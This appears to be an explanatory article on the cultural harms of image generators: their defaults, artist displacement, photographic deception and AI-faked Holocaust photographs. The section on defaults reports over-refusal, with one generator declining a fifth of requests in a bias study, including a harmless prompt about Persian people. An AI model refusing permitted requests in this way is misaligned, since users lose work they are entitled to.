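# Cultural harms of image generators: distorted history and art, and the displacement of artists

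## Image generators, the people who make images, and three kinds of cultural harm

An image generator is a computer model that turns a written request, called a prompt, and sometimes an existing picture, into a new image. The first generators the public could use without writing code, including Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, came out in 2022. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini have since added image generation, so anyone with a phone can ask for a product photo, a portrait in oils or a street scene from the 1840s.

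Critics say image generators do several kinds of cultural damage. The generators can produce photographs of events that never happened, altered versions of famous paintings and stereotyped pictures of whole peoples, and they compete for work with the artists whose pictures they were trained on. Judging these criticisms takes some knowledge of how the models work, how image-makers earn a living and how economists measure lost work.

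### From noise to picture

Most generators are diffusion models, which their makers train on a very large collection of captioned images. During training, a program adds random noise, like static on an old television, to one of these images. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) writes the noisy version at step t as α_t z₀ plus noise of strength σ_t, where z₀ is the clean image and the two coefficients set how much of the image and how much noise the result contains. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and the caption, and has to predict the noise. Whenever the prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the network a little. After enough rounds, the network can predict which noise to remove from a noisy image captioned "a dog on a beach", which amounts to having learned what pictures with that caption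 tend to look like.

To make a new image, the program runs the process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, the network predicts the noise using the user's prompt as a guide, and the program removes part of it and repeats the cycle. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model Yamamoto and colleagues examined, ran for 28 steps. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Some generators, including the first DALL-E of 2021, instead build an image piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence, but they also learn from captioned images which words and visual features usually occur together.

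This procedure does not check pictures against the world. Training rewards good predictions about existing images, so a prompt yields an image that could plausibly have had those words as its caption. For subjects that photographers have covered thoroughly, such as the Eiffel Tower, plausible images are mostly accurate. For a 1911 protest that no camera recorded, the generator will produce an equally sharp picture based on what photographs of that period usually contain, and viewers cannot tell from its sharpness whether it is accurate. Newer models get more facts right. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports more accurate content in images that include real-world information. The release's safety document, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, warns that the added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events.

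### Defaults

Every prompt leaves some details open. The prompt "a cookie" doesn't specify a shape, for example, but the picture must show one. A generator's default is what it draws when the prompt leaves a detail open.

Yamamoto and colleagues studied when such details take form. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal state partway through, including 3,000 questions on things the prompt had left out. At step 6 the language model was already close to its later accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint. Its accuracy on textures, clothing, hair and colour improved a great deal by step 21. This is consistent with the generator settling the composition before details such as clothing. A poor early score is weaker evidence than a good one, though, because the information may be present in a form the language model cannot decode.

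When prompts leave details open, image generators can produce very little variety. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) used 12 models to generate 720,000 images of 100 everyday things from such prompts, and a question-answering model to record what each image showed. It found that 98% of the cookies were round. It scored variety by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of images with each possible value, divided by the maximum possible for that number of values. A score of 1 means an even spread, and 0 means every image is the same in that respect. For example, if cookies could be either round or square and 98% were round, the score would be about 0.14. No model averaged above 0.64, and larger models tended to score lower. Those models are now old, but *Breaking the Lock-in* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2026) reports that recent ones still often produce overly similar images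 for one prompt. It traces this to an average component of the network's internal features, which converges early to nearly the same value whatever the starting noise.

Rassin and colleagues attribute the defaults to captions that leave out the obvious. People caption a photo of a round cookie "cookie", so the word alone comes to mean a round one. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested the link to training data by training a generator on a known collection of captioned images. They scored how lopsided the collection and the generator's output each were on every attribute of 30 kinds of object, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. There were exceptions. For example, flying birds were fairly common in the collection, but the generator drew perched ones unless told otherwise.

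Teotia and colleagues also separated what a model does by default from what it can do. All four generators in their main comparison drew passenger planes and wooden tables when the prompt said only "airplane" or "table", but some easily drew a military plane or a glass table when asked. Makers can set how strongly each step pushes the image towards the prompt, which involves a modest trade-off. Raising that setting from 2.0 to 7.5 on one model increased its score for obeying explicit requests from 0.261 to 0.315 but lowered its score for balanced defaults from 0.839 to 0.802.

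A user who knows what to ask for can often override a default. This helps less when the subject is history or a foreign culture, because someone who does not know what a medieval market looked like cannot write the correction into the prompt. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake" that always comes out tall, tiered and white, as an illustration, not a measured result. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that Midjourney falls back on familiar motifs when a prompt contains terms that its training data did not cover. The name of a little-documented village festival might well produce one of these motifs.

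Image generators' defaults do not simply mirror the world. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that, given prompts such as "a person" and "someone", OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly male-presenting people, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, drew mostly female-presenting ones. The two models therefore cannot both be copying the same population.

Some commercial services have another model rewrite the prompt before it reaches the generator, a step known as prompt revision, and many block certain requests. In the tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotyped defaults, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and for 44.0% of those about race. One refused prompt was for "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook". OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused 0.3% of requests.

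### Who makes, sells and buys images

Four groups have a stake in image generators. Model makers such as OpenAI, Google and Midjourney build them. Platforms host or sell pictures. Buyers range from publishers and game studios to a bakery that needs a sign. The fourth group is artists, some of whom earn a living from their work, while many more draw or take photographs without expecting to. The groups overlap. Adobe, for example, sells Photoshop to artists and also makes a generator, Firefly.

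Professional image-makers usually earn money from several sources. A commission is a fee for a picture made to a client's order. A licence is permission to use an existing picture for a stated purpose, such as one book cover, while the artist normally keeps the copyright. In stock sales, a library offers licences for the same photograph to thousands of customers and passes the photographer a share of each sale. Some artists also have subscribers who pay monthly for extra work, and some earn a salary from a studio.

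Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, describe how this works on Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, with more than 100 million registered users. Artists post pictures for free to gather an audience, then sell subscriptions, take paid requests or sell printed books. Their later income therefore depends on attention, which for amateurs is often the only reward. Pixiv takes 10% of subscriptions and requests sold on the site, charges viewers for premium accounts and runs advertisements. All this revenue depends on the number of active users, so a large influx of generated pictures can increase it even while taking viewers away from people who draw by hand.

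Artists also supply model makers with training data, mostly without choosing to. OpenAI lists publicly available internet material among its training data, along with data from partners and users. Kim and colleagues note that the people whose work is used for training are rarely paid.

### How many images, and how many people

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models. *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app produced more than 150 million images a day in August, or over a billion a week. The two companies' tools together produce more than 4 billion images a week, not counting Midjourney or the many models people run on their own computers. ChatGPT's image feature arrived in spring 2025, when pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli were popular. About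 130 million people made 700 million images with it in the first week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. OpenAI's weekly total has since grown more than fourfold, though the newer figure also includes images made through other firms' software.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 24% of US adults use chatbots to create or edit images or videos, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that 9% of people across six countries generate images with AI weekly, up from 5% a year earlier.

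These totals alone are a poor measure of harm, because they include every discarded attempt and many jokes and portraits that nobody would have paid for. Other pictures are closer to paid work. OpenAI offers templates for posters, flyers and product photos, and Google mentions small businesses that make marketing material.

### Three kinds of harm

Misrepresentation happens when an image gives its viewers a false belief about an event, a work of art or a people. It harms the viewers and the people whose history or customs the image gets wrong, even if nobody loses money.

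Displacement occurs when artists lose commissions, income or their occupation because buyers use generated images instead. It does not depend on accuracy, since an accurate picture of a croissant on a café menu can replace an illustrator's work as easily as a misleading one. But the café displaces an artist only if it would probably have hired one otherwise. If the owner would have printed the menu without pictures, the owner benefits without any artist losing a fee.

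The remaining harm is to the culture itself. When fewer artists work, it loses new styles, skills that pass from one generation to the next, and careful records of places and people. This loss affects everyone, including people who never buy a picture. It often follows from displacement, but either can occur with little or none of the other. Illustrators might lose their fees but keep drawing in the evenings, so that the culture loses less than they do. Artists with secure incomes might stop publishing because they do not want their work in training data, and the culture would lose that work even though nobody had been displaced.

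A single image can cause all three harms. Suppose a magazine runs an article on a famine of the 1840s, decades before newspapers began to print photographs, and the editor generates a "photograph" of starving villagers where the magazine used to hire an illustrator who researched the period. Readers believe the photograph is real. The illustrator loses the fee, and nobody does the research that would have produced a new, careful picture of the event. If a hobbyist who never hired anyone posted the same image, it would only misrepresent the famine. A teenager who generates comics instead of spending years learning to draw deceives no one and takes no one's job, yet the culture may end up with one illustrator fewer. It may also gain a comic by someone who would never have learned to draw, which is why the loss to culture is the hardest of the harms to establish.

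The distinction matters because the harms need different remedies. A clear label on the famine picture would correct the readers' belief, but the illustrator would still need to be paid.

### Measuring lost work

Researchers can study misrepresentation by comparing images with the historical record or by asking viewers what they believe. Displacement is harder to study, because it requires knowing how much work artists would have had without generators. Artists' pay and output change for many reasons, so a fall after a generator's release might have happened anyway.

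Economists often handle this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that was less affected. Take an invented website where illustrators and comic artists post their work. A new generator makes good single pictures but cannot yet keep a character's face the same from panel to panel, so it competes with the illustrators far more than with the comic artists. Average monthly posts per artist look like this:

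| | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Comic artists | 12 | 11 | −1 |

Illustrators posted five fewer pictures a month, but the generator may not have caused the whole drop. Comic artists also posted one fewer, perhaps because the site was losing users or because it was summer. Subtracting their change gives an estimated effect of −5 − (−1) = −4 pictures a month. Using percentages gives a slightly smaller estimate. Comic artists' posts fell by a twelfth, so illustrators on the same path would have posted about 18.3 pictures, 3.3 more than they did.

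The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved together if the generator had never appeared. Researchers usually check whether they did so in the months before the release, which can support the assumption but cannot prove that they would have continued to. The estimate can also be wrong if the generator affects the comparison group. It will be too large if illustrators switch to comics and raise output there, and too small if the generator also hurts comic artists.

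Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison on the real Pixiv, around the October 2022 launch of NovelAI's generator for anime-style pictures. In the following month, generators accounted for about 22% of new illustration posts and 4% of new comics. Comic artists were therefore less exposed than illustrators, but still somewhat exposed. The comparison would not measure any harm that affected both groups equally, such as viewers leaving the site.

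## When a generated image misrepresents an event or a work

A generated image misrepresents an event or a work when it gives viewers false beliefs about it, whether or not anyone intends this. A teacher who puts an inaccurate generated picture of a Roman kitchen on a worksheet misleads the class by accident. An image can also be wildly false without misrepresenting anything, since a picture of Napoleon on a motorcycle gives an ordinary adult no wrong idea about him. Somebody will believe even that picture, so the sensible test is what an ordinary viewer would believe on seeing the image where it actually appears.

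### Five cases

A fabricated record is a generated image that somebody presents as a photograph or document of a real event. It leads viewers to believe that an event took place, or that a camera recorded one that did. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes an online community that invents alternative histories and illustrates them, for example with pictures of a "2001 Great Cascadia Earthquake & Tsunami" that never happened. The community treats these pictures as fiction, but they would become fabricated records if somebody posted them elsewhere as news photographs.

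When an error is unintended, the person who made the image is often the first to believe it. In *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (2023), the philosopher P.D. Magnus asked Stable Diffusion for a "historically accurate" portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and got Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. That error is obvious, but errors of custom and dress are harder to catch. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) lists "sociocultural implausibilities" among five kinds of flaw, alongside bad anatomy and violations of physics. Unlike a six-fingered hand, a wrong uniform is noticeable only to someone who knows uniforms. Roland Meyer, who studies digital image culture at the University of Zurich, points to one source of such errors in inside-it.ch's *Wie generative KI unser Bild der Geschichte verändert*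 (2026), a column on how generative AI changes our picture of history. Generators learn from historical photographs but also from stock pictures, advertisements and film stills, and their training does not separate documents from fictions. A generated image of the Middle Ages may therefore draw heavily on films.

An image generator can alter an existing painting or photograph, for instance by continuing a landscape past the frame. Viewers who mistake the altered version for the original form a false belief about what the artist made. People who have never seen the original are the easiest to mislead.

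An image that imitates an artist's style can mislead people about who made it. Sometimes it also misleads them about when it was made, because users can now prompt for the look of photographs from any period, as Palmer and Sluis (2024) argue in *The Automation of Style*. Many style imitations mislead no one. Few people who saw the Ghibli-style portraits of spring 2025 can have thought that the studio drew them, and any harm those portraits did was of another kind.

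A stereotype differs from the other cases because it can mislead viewers about a people even when every picture is accurate. Some Dutch people do wear clogs, but someone who only sees pictures of Dutch people in clogs will get the wrong idea of the country, and a fact-checker who examines the pictures one at a time will find nothing to correct. The problem is even harder with pictures of the past. *Synthetic History* (2025) describes a dilemma between depicting past societies accurately and repeating their exclusions. The same dilemma lay behind the 2024 dispute over Gemini's historical images.

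### The argument from the photographic look

A cartoon of a 1911 protest and a photorealistic picture of it may contain the same mistakes, yet critics worry far more about the photorealistic one. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People take a photograph as a trace of what stood before the camera.
2. A generated image can look like a photograph without being such a trace.
3. Viewers rely on the look.
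4. So a generated image that looks like a photograph misleads them, even when every detail in it is plausible.

The philosopher Kendall Walton gives the classic account of photographs as traces in *Transparent Pictures* (1984). He calls photographs transparent because someone who looks at a photograph of Lincoln literally sees Lincoln, much as someone with a telescope sees the moon. If Lincoln had been smiling, the photograph would have shown a smile whatever the photographer believed, whereas a painter who missed the smile would have left it out.

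Few philosophers accept that we literally see the dead in photographs. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, reply that seeing an object, even in a mirror, involves a process that carries information about where the object is in relation to the viewer. If the object moves, its image in the mirror changes, but a photograph of Lincoln stays the same wherever anyone carries it. Cohen and Meskin still agree that photographs carry information about how things looked, and the argument about generated images relies only on that point.

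The claim that generated images, unlike photographs, are not traces of their subjects is open to dispute. PetaPixel's *A Necessary Critique of Fontcuberta's Algorithmic Photography* (2026) treats the two as obviously different in kind, because light makes photographs and computation makes generated images. Magnus finds this distinction harder to defend. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, photographs of him would show a man without a nose, and a generator trained on them would probably draw him without one too, whatever its user believed. So the generated portrait depends on Lincoln's real face, somewhat as a photograph of a photograph does.

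Magnus's solution uses another of Walton's conditions. People who misread a photograph confuse things that look alike, such as a house and a barn, while people who misread a written description confuse similar words, such as "house" and "horse". Generators work from text, so their images are open to both kinds of mistake. When Magnus typed "Ehbruham Lynkon", the generator produced a man who looked little like Lincoln. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs.

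Spelling is a weak basis for the distinction, since a chatbot that revises prompts could correct the name. A better distinction is between the person and the occasion. A generated image of Lincoln in a pom-pom hat may preserve something of his face, by way of old photographs. It preserves nothing of an occasion on which he wore the hat, because there was none and the hat came from the prompt. A generated picture of an event can thus be a faint trace of how people and places generally looked without being a trace of the event itself, which is what its viewers think they are getting.

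Bátori (2015), in *Photographic Deception*, argues that people assume a picture came from a camera unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Chuck Close's *Big Self-Portrait* (1968) is a painting that looks like a photograph, and viewers who find this out stop treating its details as evidence of Close's face. Cohen and Meskin similarly argue that viewers sort a picture into a familiar type and trust it as far as they trust the type. An accurate portrait painting gets less trust than a snapshot because most viewers cannot tell it from a flattering painting. Sorting by appearance worked well while nearly everything that looked like a photograph came from a camera. Cohen and Meskin add that this trust depends on how people have used pictures in the past, so it could change.

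Suppose the generated picture of the 1911 protest gets everything right by luck, including the square, the banners and the hats. Its viewers have true beliefs about the protest, but they also falsely believe that a photographer was there. This matters because people use photographs to check other sources. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) describes seeing Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a Sicilian temple and feeling that something was off. A photograph showed that Klenze had painted the temple from an impossible angle for the sake of the composition. A generated photograph of the temple would have seemed just as conclusive. If historians disagree about whether women led the 1911 march, a generated picture with women at the front looks like an answer, although it is not evidence. A plausible picture makes this worse because it gives viewers no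 reason to check.

The argument would fail if viewers stopped trusting images that look like photographs altogether, but Rini thinks that would be worse. Rini writes about video and audio, which now discourage lying because a recording might expose the lie. If people come to doubt every recording, a liar can dismiss a real one as fake. Historical photographs that now refute denials could be dismissed in the same way.

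### Faked photographs before AI

Photographers staged and doctored pictures long before computers. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) describes Eugène Appert, who in the 1870s sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city in 1871. Appert photographed the locations, posed actors, pasted in the heads of real people and painted on smoke and blood. Much of the French public seems to have believed the pictures were real. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine declared that "everybody fakes", and in the 1920s and 1930s the *New York Evening Graphic* printed many composites like Appert's.

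This history shows that the problem predates image generators, though fabricated records still do harm, as Appert's did by misleading buyers about the Commune. It also challenges Rini's fear of a general collapse of trust. If fakery alone destroyed trust in photographs, American newspaper readers should have lost theirs by the 1890s. According to the historian Andie Tucher, whom the Cardiff essay cites, photographers instead argued over what was acceptable and built the norms of photojournalism.

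That is encouraging, though the remedy may not carry over easily to generated images. Photojournalists had reputations and jobs to lose, while most people who make generated images belong to no profession that could expel them. Appert also needed a studio, a stock of portraits and skill with scissors, whereas writing a prompt takes a few seconds.

### Leutze's flag

Emanuel Leutze's *Washington Crossing the Delaware*, perhaps the best-known American history painting, shows George Washington's boat on the icy river at Christmas 1776, forty years before Leutze was born. EDSITEment's *Emanuel Leutze's Symbolic Scene of Washington Crossing the Delaware* notes that the flag in the boat was not designed until 1777. Smarthistory's *An American icon (made in Germany)* adds that the boat is too small for its twelve men, that the crossing took place in the middle of the night, not at dawn, and that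 the river looks like the Rhine. Museums proudly display the painting despite these errors, so it is fair to ask why a generated picture with the wrong flag should trouble anyone.

Leutze's painting misrepresents the crossing to anyone who comes away believing that the flag was there. But viewers know that it isn't a photograph and that painters arrange scenes, so when a history book contradicts the painting, they believe the book. They can also ask why Leutze chose the flag, which stands for the unity of the states. A wrong flag in a generated picture may be the generator's default rather than anyone's choice.

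The comparison does hold for some generated images. An image in the style of an oil painting of the crossing can get details wrong, as Leutze did, but it doesn't look like a record of the event. A photographic look doesn't always deceive people either, since audiences of costume dramas know they are watching actors.

### Can a label remove the deceit?

If audiences can learn how to watch costume dramas, perhaps they can learn to read clearly labelled generated images. Bátori's discussion of black-and-white photographs shows how this might work. A red coat and a green one may come out the same shade of grey, but viewers don't conclude that the world used to be grey, because they know how black-and-white photography works.

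Labels on generated images haven't reached that point, and they have side effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels lowered belief in false claims illustrated with generated images, but also made participants more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims with labelled generated ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports, in a review of earlier work on credibility warnings, that when only some items carry a warning, the others gain credibility. Someone like Appert who ignored the labelling rules would therefore benefit from other people's compliance.

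Labels are worth having, but viewers who accept one may still be influenced by what they saw. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which 175, 275 and 223 participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or a moral offence. The video influenced even participants who had first been warned that it was fake. A still picture of a medieval market may well leave a weaker impression than a video of a confession.

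### One picture, four captions

The words around a picture can change how viewers react to it. Bátori's example is a real photograph of a man on subway tracks, which could pass for a film still. Viewers react very differently once they learn that it ran on the front page of the *New York Post* in 2012 and that a train killed the man moments later. *How to Do Things with Pictures* argues more generally that a labeled picture can work like a declarative sentence.

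In an invented case, a flood wrecks a small river town in 1868, and no photographer is present. Someone later generates a sepia picture of a family on a roof with the water up to the eaves, and four people use it.

The first prints it in a local history book as "Survivors of the flood, 1868. Town archive." Readers now believe that this family existed and that a photographer reached them. Both beliefs are false, even if the water did reach the eaves. If the author knows this, the caption is a lie, and arguably so is the picture. Oxford University Press' *How pictures can lie* (2019) defines a lie as an act, with or without words, by which people commit themselves to something they believe to be false. Its example is a photograph that *The Mirror* edited for a 1997 front page so that Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed seemed about to kiss. The newspaper could hardly deny having told readers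 that the two were facing each other.

Suppose a museum labels a generated picture "How the flood may have looked. Generated from survivors' letters." Visitors know from the label that the picture isn't a photograph, but they expect the letters to support what it shows. If the letters describe the water but never mention roofs, and the generator has drawn slate where the town had thatch, the picture misleads visitors about the town because they can't tell which details come from the letters. The museum could fix this by listing which details are guesswork.

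A publisher then puts the picture on the cover of a novel. Readers won't think the family is real, but they may still assume that the clothes and houses are roughly accurate.

Finally, a brewery uses it on a poster with the words "We came through 1868." Viewers expect advertisers to stage things, and Bátori notes that few people take the models in fashion magazines at face value, so hardly anyone will care whether the family existed. But if the brewery opened in 2015, the poster misleads viewers about the brewery's age, and a staged photograph with actors would too.

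The image is identical in all four uses, so software that examines only the file cannot establish whether it misrepresents anything. A "Made with AI" label would correct the history book's false record, but it would not help with the museum's roofs or the brewery's age. Captions also get lost when people copy pictures. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found photorealistic scenes of historical events and characters, which it calls "impossible photography", among the results for #history on Instagram and TikTok. Without a caption, viewers have only the picture's appearance to go by, and its photorealism suggests a record of a real event. A museum that wants to avoid misleading people who see a copy of its reconstruction without the caption would do better to commission, or generate, something that looks like a drawing.

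### Karl Marx on camera

Meyer describes a harder case. Clips on social media show Karl Marx giving lively lectures on surplus value and exploitation. Marx died in 1883, twelve years before the Lumière brothers presented cinema to the public in Paris, so the footage cannot be real. The account that made the clips openly credits "AI magic", and what Marx says in them largely matches his published writings. Meyer concludes that the clips are not disinformation.

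That is mostly right under the definition of misrepresentation. Viewers who know roughly when film began won't mistake a clip of Marx for real footage, and those who don't can read the account's description. Someone who receives only the clip, forwarded by a friend, may still believe that Marx was filmed and that he gestured as the clip shows, though they would also get a fair summary of his ideas.

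The same account has also animated Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault. These clips are more likely to deceive, because real footage of both exists. Viewers could mistake an invented clip of Arendt for a genuine one, and a student might quote words from it that she never spoke on camera. Viewers of Marx have some protection because no real footage of him could exist, but viewers of Arendt must rely on the label alone.

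Meyer complains that people who are used to seeing everything filmed come to feel the absence of pictures as a gap that generators could fill. That absence is itself a historical fact. We have no film of Marx because he lived before cinema, and other people left few pictures because nobody with a camera thought them worth the trouble. When plausible substitutes are always available, people are less likely to ask why the pictures are missing.

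A colourised photograph contains more invention than an ordinary photograph but less than the Marx clips. In a colourised portrait, the outlines still come from the sitter, but a person or program has guessed the colours. Viewers discount obvious tinting, but realistic colour encourages them to trust the colours as well as the outlines, even though it is usually impossible to tell from the original greys whether a coat was red or green. This is a small misrepresentation, and a note about the colours can largely correct it. A generator that redraws the whole picture while colouring it may also change the face, and if it does, the portrait is an altered work.

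### Wrongs without deception

Many false pictures neither deceive nor hurt anyone. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) studies people who edit their own photographs with AI as a way of remembering, and who know what they have changed. Other pictures do damage even among people who know they are fake. Rini quotes a Reddit user who wanted a deepfake to ruin the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov and expected it to work although "everyone will know it's fake". PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports experiments in two countries in which viewers mostly recognised videos of politicians as fake, but the politicians' reputations suffered anyway. The Cardiff essay makes a similar point about the *Graphic*'s sexualised composites, which could demean women whether or not readers believed them. None of this is misrepresentation in the defined sense, because nobody ends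 up with a false belief about an event, and the harmful cases are closer to insult.

People have long disagreed about whether anyone can wrong the dead in this way. Some argue that a dead person has no experiences left to make worse. But most people think that a daughter who breaks a promise to her dying father wrongs him, and not only the relatives who hear about it. Anyone who accepts this has reason to object to a clip in which Marx endorses a bank, but much less reason to object to the existing clips, which stay close to what Marx wrote and differ little from an actor's performance in a play about him.

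Descendants are alive, so the case that they are harmed doesn't depend on that dispute. A granddaughter may have only one photograph of her grandfather and find that everyone else knows him by versions strangers have generated. Communities can be harmed in a similar way. Meyer thinks the sentimental fake scenes from Nazi concentration camps that now circulate as clickbait trivialise the real crimes. That would injure survivors and their families even if every viewer recognised the fakes.

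Generated images can misrepresent people even when they are made for a good cause. The exhibition *Versäumte Bilder*, or "missed pictures", has toured since 2024 with AI-generated scenes from the lives of women scientists whom photographers neglected. One of them is Elisabeth Schiemann, a German botanist and geneticist who took part in the resistance to the Nazis and became a professor only at 65. The exhibition is open about how it made the pictures. According to Meyer, those of Schiemann show a generic young woman who dances happily through a Berlin street and hardly resembles the Schiemann of the few surviving photographs. Critics said that the exhibition had made the real scientists invisible a second time.

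## Fabricated photographs of historical events

The best-documented cases are fake photographs of the Holocaust, which began to spread on Facebook in spring 2025. One post showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and claimed she was Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. According to CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025), no such victim existed and the photo came from an image generator.

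Other posts used real victims. The Auschwitz Museum regularly posts victims' photographs with short biographies. In May 2025 it complained that a Facebook page called 90's History was copying the names, dates and facts from these posts and putting generated portraits beside them. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) gives the museum's example, Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish boy whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz on 2 September 1942 and killed. The museum had already posted a real photograph of him. JNS's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims* reports that the museum called such portraits "a profound act of disrespect".

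Some pages took names from the database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, and invented lives for them. EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025), an investigation by two journalists, found several different generated portraits of a Bluma Kestenberg, supposedly born in Kraków in 1928 and killed in Auschwitz in 1943. The database lists only two women of that name, born in 1889 and 1909. A relative searching for either woman may now find portraits of the invented child.

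Some of these posts also depict real survivors. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers, 2026) describes one about Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland. It pairs a vintage-looking photo of Kraus at eight, without the glasses he wore at that age, with the claim that he was born in Czechoslovakia in 1936 and deported to Auschwitz. The birthplace and year are wrong, and his family's train never reached Auschwitz because bombs had hit a bridge. "It is made up, but not totally," Kraus said. The true parts make the post harder to recognize as fake, since a reader who looks Kraus up will find that he is a real survivor and doctor.

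In July 2025 an AI-generated picture of an emaciated Auschwitz prisoner playing the violin spread across several platforms, and one Facebook post of it was shared more than 12,000 times. The caption said that "Henek" had to play while other prisoners walked to the gas chamber, and that a teenage girl thanked him on her way. EBU Spotlight's *Auschwitz Memorial steps in over viral AI photo of violinist* reports the museum's objections. The camp's orchestras mainly played when columns of prisoners marched out to work and back, and a girl was unlikely to have passed the men's orchestra, which played in the men's camp. The violin in the picture also has only three strings.

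Some people who had shared the picture defended it anyway. The American actor Michael Rapaport apologised but said that it could have been real, and a Facebook user said that its authenticity was irrelevant because it countered the trivialisation of the Holocaust. That defence might suit a history painting such as Leutze's, but people had shared the violinist as a photograph, and it gave them a false idea of how the camp worked. The picture may also help Holocaust deniers. Pawel Sawicki, a spokesperson for the museum, warned in EDMO's investigation that once fake victims appear, someone may claim that the real ones were invented too.

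### The memorials' open letter

On 13 January 2026, German concentration camp memorials, archives and museums published an open letter to social media platforms, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). They complained of a surge of AI slop, generated material posted in bulk to attract clicks, with little care for truth or quality. According to the letter, content farms, which mass-produce cheap material for advertising or platform payments, exploit the emotional force of the Holocaust to reach as many people as possible, while others want to change the history by diluting the facts or swapping the roles of victims and perpetrators.

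The memorials demanded that platforms look for such content themselves instead of waiting for complaints, and let users report it as misinformation. They wanted accounts that spread it barred from every programme that pays creators. They also asked platforms to label all AI-generated content, remove posts that break the labelling rule, and work with memorials and archives to improve detection.

There is less public evidence for the revisionist motive than for the commercial one. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, points to generated images of well-fed prisoners that suggest the camps were not so bad. CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026), which quotes Wagner, also reports that the Anne Frank Educational Center in Frankfurt has warned of a flood of material that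 denies the Holocaust or ridicules its victims. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* forecasts, without having observed a case, that autocratic governments could use generated images to illustrate a rewritten national past and prepare their people for war.

The practice continued after the letter. On 9 August 2026 the Auschwitz Museum again called on platforms to restrict Holocaust stories with generated pictures, which it said "replace authentic historical evidence with fiction".

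### A hundred posts from one summer

Memorials usually know AI-generated images and videos of concentration camps from single examples. For a broader picture, Possin (2026) collected 50 images and 50 videos that 60 Facebook accounts posted between 1 June and 7 August 2026. The Hamburg memorials foundation published the analysis, *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history"), in September. The search began with Neuengamme, a camp in Hamburg, but only 15 of the posts were set there. The rest came from Facebook's recommendations and general searches for concentration camps, and most of them mention better-known camps such as Auschwitz.

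Possin sorted the posts by what they show. A post could fall into several categories.

| What the post shows | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Prisoners helping or comforting one another | 33% |
| Portrait of a single prisoner | 30% |
| Grateful prisoners with their liberators | 28% |
| Child prisoners | 24% |
| Prisoners as a faceless crowd | 19% |
| The camp as the liberators saw it | 19% |
| Perpetrators and their brutality | 18% |
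| Forced labour | 10% |
| Acts of remembrance | 5% |

Dead or badly injured prisoners appear in only 11% of posts, perhaps because of platform rules on violence. Barbed wire or fences appear in 69% and deep mud in 45%, while strong sunshine is rare. About two thirds of the posts are in black and white or sepia. Captions have a median length of 104 words and usually describe a specific event, such as prisoners sharing bread. In 24% of posts, the caption shows signs of copying, such as a stray "See less" at the end.

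The open letter had accused AI slop of minimising the Holocaust, while Possin concludes that the posts romanticise it more than they play it down. The two overlap, because a viewer who knows the camps mainly from scenes of kindness and rescue will imagine them as milder than they were. Generated pictures of other atrocities may have a similar slant. *Metaphor, multimodality and generative AI* summarises research by Laba and colleagues, who found that generated images of Russia's invasion of Ukraine tended to leave out death, injury and the suffering of children and refugees.

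The sample is small and not random. To keep it varied, Possin limited the number of posts from the busiest accounts, so the sample understates how much a few accounts dominate. It also provides little evidence about revisionism. None of the nine categories consists of revisionist material, but people who mock victims or deny the gas chambers may post on other platforms or without naming a camp.

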